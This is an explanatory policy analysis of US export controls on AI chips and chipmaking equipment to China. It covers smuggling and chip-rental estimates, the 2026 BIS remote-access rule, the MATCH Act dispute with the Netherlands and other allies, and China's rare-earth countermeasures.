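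Nobody knows how many AI chips China would have without the controls, but Nvidia's earlier sales allow a rough guess. Until late 2023, China and a few other restricted destinations accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A fifth of the world's AI chips would be equivalent to 4 million H100s, while ChinaTalk counts the equivalent of about 1.8 million inside China, including smuggled chips. Revenue is a poor proxy for computing power, and Chinese companies might not have increased their spending as much as American companies did. Even so, the controls are more likely to have reduced China's access by a large amount than not at all.

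### Legal sales and the H20 and H200 decisions

China bought about 86 per cent of its legally acquired computing power after the first AI chip controls of October 2022. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay under the 2022 thresholds while keeping nearly the same arithmetic speed as the banned models. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of these chips before BIS restricted them a year later.

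Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. This made it weak for training models but very good for running them, so its score in H100-equivalents understates its value. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July, but China then limited imports of it.

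The more powerful H200 has had a similar history. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS can approve sales of the chip to China case by case. In April, ChinaTalk described orders for the chip as in regulatory limbo. In May, Tom's Hardware quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the company had "dropped to zero" in China.

Large H200 sales to China would matter, because the chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit arithmetic as Huawei's newest Ascend. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. The FDPR gives the US government the power to refuse these sales, but the government can choose not to use that power.

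### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, then scales up the total by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by plausible sales per dealer, which gives about 700,000.

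Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them. The detection rate is even less reliable, because Epoch AI based it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

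Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The records include ordinary servers, which China can buy freely, so the paper relies on the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is hard to explain without AI chips.

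Smuggling is mainly a failure of enforcement, since the rules already covered the smuggled chips, but licensing policy affects how profitable smuggling is. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, when Nvidia could not sell the H20 there.

### Renting

The controls did not cover renting computing power abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in Shanghai.

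ChinaTalk's figure for renting is its least certain, and depends heavily on the size of one cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That reason seems weak, because the heaviest traffic in training runs between chips in the same data centre, so their distance from the engineers matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

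### How BIS responded

BIS dealt with the foundry problem first, through its due diligence rule of January 2025. A foundry must now presume that an advanced processor is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a, so a false description from a company like Sophgo is no longer enough to show otherwise. The presumption doesn't apply if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. A foundry can also overcome it if, for example, an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

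The interim final rule of November 2026 is aimed mainly at the renting of chips. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

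An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000 (2,000 × 8), and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B300, the threshold is about 220 chips, or three full racks. This is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips used in frontier training.

Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, because the EAR treat a change of end use within a country as a transfer. BIS is regulating the chip here, not the rental service, so the control depends on the FDPR when the chips are made in Taiwan.

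Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. That exemption could be hard to police at a company like ByteDance, which both recommends videos and trains AI models.

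The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is aimed at smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a designer in Singapore, for instance.

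Suppliers reacted within days. Sellers of Nvidia chips told smaller cloud companies that they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. It is too early to tell how much computing power Chinese companies have lost as a result. Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from China, which Nanos and colleagues count among the remaining loopholes.

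### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build its own AI chip industry. This is most plausible for software. Huawei's Ascend chips are hard to program. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI argues that export controls increase the use of Ascend chips, which exposes faults and helps Huawei fix them. The extra sales also bring Huawei revenue. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026.

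Supporters of the controls reply that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan made domestic chips a priority. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, before it lost access to TSMC. China's limits on H20 imports are better evidence, because it imposed them when the United States was willing to sell. They aren't conclusive, since Beijing may have learned from years of American restrictions not to depend on Nvidia.

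Both sides could be right about China's motives, but for now supply, not demand, limits Chinese output of AI chips, because Huawei can't get enough memory. Extra demand for its Ascend chips therefore does little to raise production in the short run, while the controls on memory and equipment limit it.

The memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce at most 18 per cent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

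The Epoch AI and ChinaTalk studies measure quantities and don't compare China with a similar industry that faced no controls. They are good evidence that Chinese output is small, but much weaker evidence of how large it would have been without the controls.

### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones. Better training methods can make up for fewer chips, and developers can learn from their rivals' published work, so this small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips they bought legally, smuggled or rented, so their results partly reflect gaps in the controls.

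A model's test scores also don't measure how many customers its developer can serve. Running a popular model takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage might limit customer numbers before it affects test scores. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, though lower prices and a different market could explain much of the gap.

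Separating the FDPR's effect from that of other controls would be even harder. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government could have restricted its sales to China by regulating Nvidia directly. The rule makes the most difference where neither the buyer nor the seller is American, as with Korean memory or the processors that TSMC made for Huawei. Without it, TSMC could still be making those processors openly.

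## How have allies and China responded?

Allied governments have adopted many of the equipment controls that Washington wanted, but they reject its claim that it can impose such controls on their companies. China has passed laws to counter foreign rules of this kind and, in October 2025, announced a similar rule for rare earths. The argument with allies now centres on the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would extend US controls to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines if the two countries' governments did not match American restrictions.

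### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States had a similar quarrel with its allies four decades earlier. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American technology licences. The licensing part worked much like the FDPR, because a turbine factory in Scotland or Italy came under US law if it used General Electric's technology.

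European governments told their companies to carry on with their contracts. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies to comply with the American order. France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to make it deliver its compressors. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to honour its contract. Washington then cut several of the companies off from American supplies, but it lifted the sanctions in November. Reagan cited a new understanding among the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, although France denied being a party to it.

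ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the chip dispute is milder than the pipeline dispute under Reagan. Reagan barely consulted the allies, whereas Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment for years. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the equipment controls threaten the income of particular companies. The point about consultation is fair, but the point about what is at stake is weaker for the Netherlands, because ASML is so large that damage to it would affect the whole Dutch economy.

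The bigger difference is how much the companies depend on American suppliers. The pipeline companies needed American technology for one project, and a French company already had a licence to make the crucial turbine parts. ASML makes some of its light sources in San Diego and needs American parts for as long as it builds machines. If the Dutch government ordered it to keep selling to China, ASML would have to choose which government to disobey, and it could lose far more than Dresser France did.

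European law offers limited protection. Since 1996, a European Union blocking statute has forbidden European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. But when the United States reimposed its Iran sanctions in 2018, most large European companies left Iran because they valued the American market more.

### The bargain over chipmaking equipment

The United States first persuaded its allies to adopt their own controls. The Netherlands had already kept ASML from sending China its most advanced machines, which print chips using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. After talks with the Biden administration, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which use an older technology based on deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories depend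 on immersion DUV machines to make their most advanced chips because they cannot buy EUV machines.

BIS soon went further than the Dutch. In October 2023 it set the de minimis threshold at zero for two less advanced immersion DUV models, so any controlled American content would bring them under the EAR if they were going to an advanced Chinese plant. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for both models, which returned licensing decisions to the Dutch government.

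Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had also told allies they might use the FDPR if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. The equipment rules of December 2024 were broad enough to cover both companies, but BIS exempted shipments from more than 30 countries whose controls it considered comparable. The list included the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, Britain and most of the EU. It left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, so companies shipping the specified machines to China from those places needed American licences.

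The exemption would not have helped South Korea's memory makers much, because it covered only equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory with American tools, and the advanced computing FDP rule has no exemption for memory from friendly countries. They therefore needed US licences to sell it to China, regardless of the South Korean government's position.

Both companies also own large memory plants in China that run on American equipment. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced those plants' standing permission to import the equipment with annual approvals for 2026. The equipment bargain protected South Korea less than the Netherlands and Japan, and South Korean companies had more to lose in China.

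### The servicing gap

The exemptions left one large difference between American and allied companies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, even models they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk.

This matters because chipmaking machines need constant servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this help, the machines in China's most advanced plants would stop working within a year.

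ChinaTalk itself doubts that a servicing ban would stop production at Chinese plants. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and many could do the same work for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs new laser components, which come from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to replace some of them, and unauthorised parts are actively traded. A ban would probably reduce the plants' output and raise their costs before it closed any of them.

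### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026, as H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate. Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a rewritten text in committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is the fullest statement of the House's approach.

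Under this text, officials would have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at comparable quality. The list would have to include everything in the main control entries for chipmaking equipment, 3B001 and 3B002, and in a wider version of an entry for less advanced DUV machines. Sales of listed equipment to anywhere in China would need a licence, which the government would normally refuse.

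A stricter set of controls would apply to three groups of Chinese plants: any plant making advanced chips, the factories of every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, and the facilities of three named companies that US controls already restrict. ChinaTalk identifies these companies as SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The text exempts existing plants that foreign companies own and operate, which would protect the Samsung and SK Hynix factories.

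The State and Commerce Departments would immediately start asking allies to adopt equivalent controls. After 240 days, they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so, or list those that had not. Commerce could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was making verifiable progress. Commerce would then have to impose US controls on equipment from countries that missed the deadline.

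Commerce could do this by removing the December 2024 exemptions, restricting the use of American components in the machines, or claiming jurisdiction over the machines directly. Under the text, a foreign machine can come within US reach if it meets the direct product test, has any controlled American content, or contains a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. Almost any modern machine would qualify. The Act would also give BIS clearer authority under US law for this part of the FDPR, but it would not answer the objection under international law.

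If an ally adopted matching controls later, Commerce could lift the American ones, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The Act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's description of the bill as making export controls almost permanent is too strong.

### The House and Senate versions

ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance and says they differ mainly in tone, with the Senate putting more weight on incentives for allies. The Senate version also gives allies much less time, 150 days compared with 240 in the House text, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June, Baumgartner kept the longer deadline in a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would also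 require officials to consult allies when drawing up the equipment list.

Negotiators seem to have settled on the shorter deadline, which Faisal (2026) gives as 150 days. By early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. It also reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

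That may be a smaller concession than it sounds. The April House text also required a licence for servicing rather than banning it. But it separately prohibited sending covered items, including parts, to the same plants if the exporter's government had not matched US controls, and licensed engineers could do little without spare parts.

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law, but Congress expected to hold the final vote before its holiday recess. The Act's chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. However, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House approved its own version of the bill in July by only 216 votes to 212.

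### The arguments over the bill

Supporters say that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies and defeats its own purpose. American toolmakers gave up sales and service work expecting allies to impose similar limits, but the allies did so only in part. ChinaTalk says that servicing in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of an allied company's income. That figure looks too high, because ASML expects all its business in China, including new machines, to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. Even so, the unequal treatment is real and hard to defend if the aim is to keep the machines in advanced Chinese plants from working.

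The Dutch government mainly objects to the method, arguing that each country should decide its own export controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026) in China's state-run *Global Times*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. At the meeting, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

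Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that Washington has sought agreement since the Biden administration and that the bill gives allies a last chance to act for themselves. ChinaTalk adds that the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted the FDPR as a way to stop banned machines from reaching China through other countries. That is weak evidence that they consent to the MATCH Act, since governments can welcome American help against smugglers and still object when Washington overrules their own licensing decisions. The open protests also matter legally. Dodge was cautious about calling the FDP rules unlawful partly because these governments were silent in 2023.

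Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls work and that there is "no leakage". But the sponsors' main complaint is about sales and servicing that European law allows, so his statement does not answer it.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a more practical argument in October, saying that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. At least in the short run, this is more convincing for etching and deposition tools than for the lithography machines ASML makes. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools already at or near the level that advanced chips require, so a ban could quickly hand Tokyo Electron's customers to Chinese competitors. China is much further behind in lithography, and losing ASML's machines could stop its advanced chipmaking for some years.

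Estimates of ASML's losses vary with how strictly Washington would apply the law. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. It describes the bill as barring ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. JPMorgan expects the controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). If China would otherwise still account for a fifth of revenue that year, ASML would lose about half its business there. JPMorgan's estimate seems more realistic, given the exemption for foreign-owned plants and the possibility of servicing licences.

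### Can companies remove American technology?

Critics of the FDPR often warn that foreign companies will remove American technology from their products to escape the rule. The best-documented precedent is from the 2000s, when the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by US arms export rules. Chinese rockets launched several of them. US officials later found that the satellites did contain some controlled parts, which an American supplier had misclassified.

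There is no comparable public case of ASML or Tokyo Electron redesigning an advanced machine to escape the FDPR. They could replace some American parts. Gigaphoton competes with Cymer in DUV lasers, and Japanese and European companies make the power supplies and wafer holders that etching machines need. Each change would be expensive and slow, because chipmakers test a machine at length before they use it in production.

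Replacing those parts would not be enough, because a single chip inside a machine can bring it under the December 2024 rules. To avoid the rules, ASML would need controller chips made in a plant with no essential American tools, and probably designed without American software. Chinese chipmakers have the strongest reason to build such plants, but even they still want American machines.

The warning is more plausible as a long-term forecast, or for simpler goods that only the older, narrower rules cover. A company choosing between two equally good suppliers today may well prefer the one with no American licensing risk. Such decisions would be hard to detect, and American suppliers could lose business because of them long before anyone built a machine without American technology.

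### China's countermeasures

China first responded by making it legally risky to comply with foreign rules. In January 2021 its commerce ministry issued blocking rules against foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with companies in third countries. A Chinese company must report such a restriction within 30 days, and the ministry can forbid people in China to comply with it. If someone complies anyway, a company that loses business as a result can sue them. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, also allows lawsuits against organisations that carry out discriminatory foreign measures. These laws give Beijing some leverage over ASML and Tokyo Electron, which have offices and staff in China.

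China then began to use its control of raw materials. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released its equipment rules, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It added that anyone in any country who passed these materials from China to American buyers would be liable.

On 9 October 2025 the ministry announced a rule that closely resembled the American ones. Companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods, such as magnets and parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. A magnet assembly worth $10,000 would need a licence if it contained $10 of Chinese rare earths, whereas the usual American de minimis threshold would cover the same assembly only if it contained more than $2,500 of controlled American content. Like the American direct product rule, the Chinese rule also covered goods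 made abroad with certain domestic technology, in this case for processing rare earths or making magnets. The ministry said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or the equipment that produces them.

American officials condemned China's rule as an attempt to control the world's supply chains, much the same complaint that European governments make about the FDPR. China could make the threat because it refines most of the world's rare earths, just as the United States relies on its position in chip design software and equipment. Under both systems, a company like ASML could need American permission to sell a machine and Chinese permission to obtain the magnets for it.

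The rule never took full effect. In November 2025, under the deal in which BIS paused its Affiliates Rule, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It did not repeal them, so a company that relies on either suspension needs to confirm that Beijing has extended it.

Beijing has also objected to the MATCH Act. In July it denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ChinaTalk thinks China might retaliate less against a law from Congress than against a decision by President Trump, because Trump could say he had no choice about the law. But it also accepts that China may not care about this difference and may restrict rare earths anyway. That seems at least as likely,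 since Beijing's 2025 rare earth controls won it a concession within weeks.
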